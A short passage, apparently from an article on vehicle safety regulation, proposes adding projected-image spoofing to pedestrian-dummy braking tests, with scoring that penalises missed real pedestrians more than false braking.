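Regulators could adapt existing tests to include spoofing. On a track that already has a pedestrian dummy, testers could add a projector and run the car past the dummy and the projected image in random order. The test would have to penalise failing to brake for the dummy much more heavily than braking for the projection, or carmakers could pass by making their cars less likely to brake.
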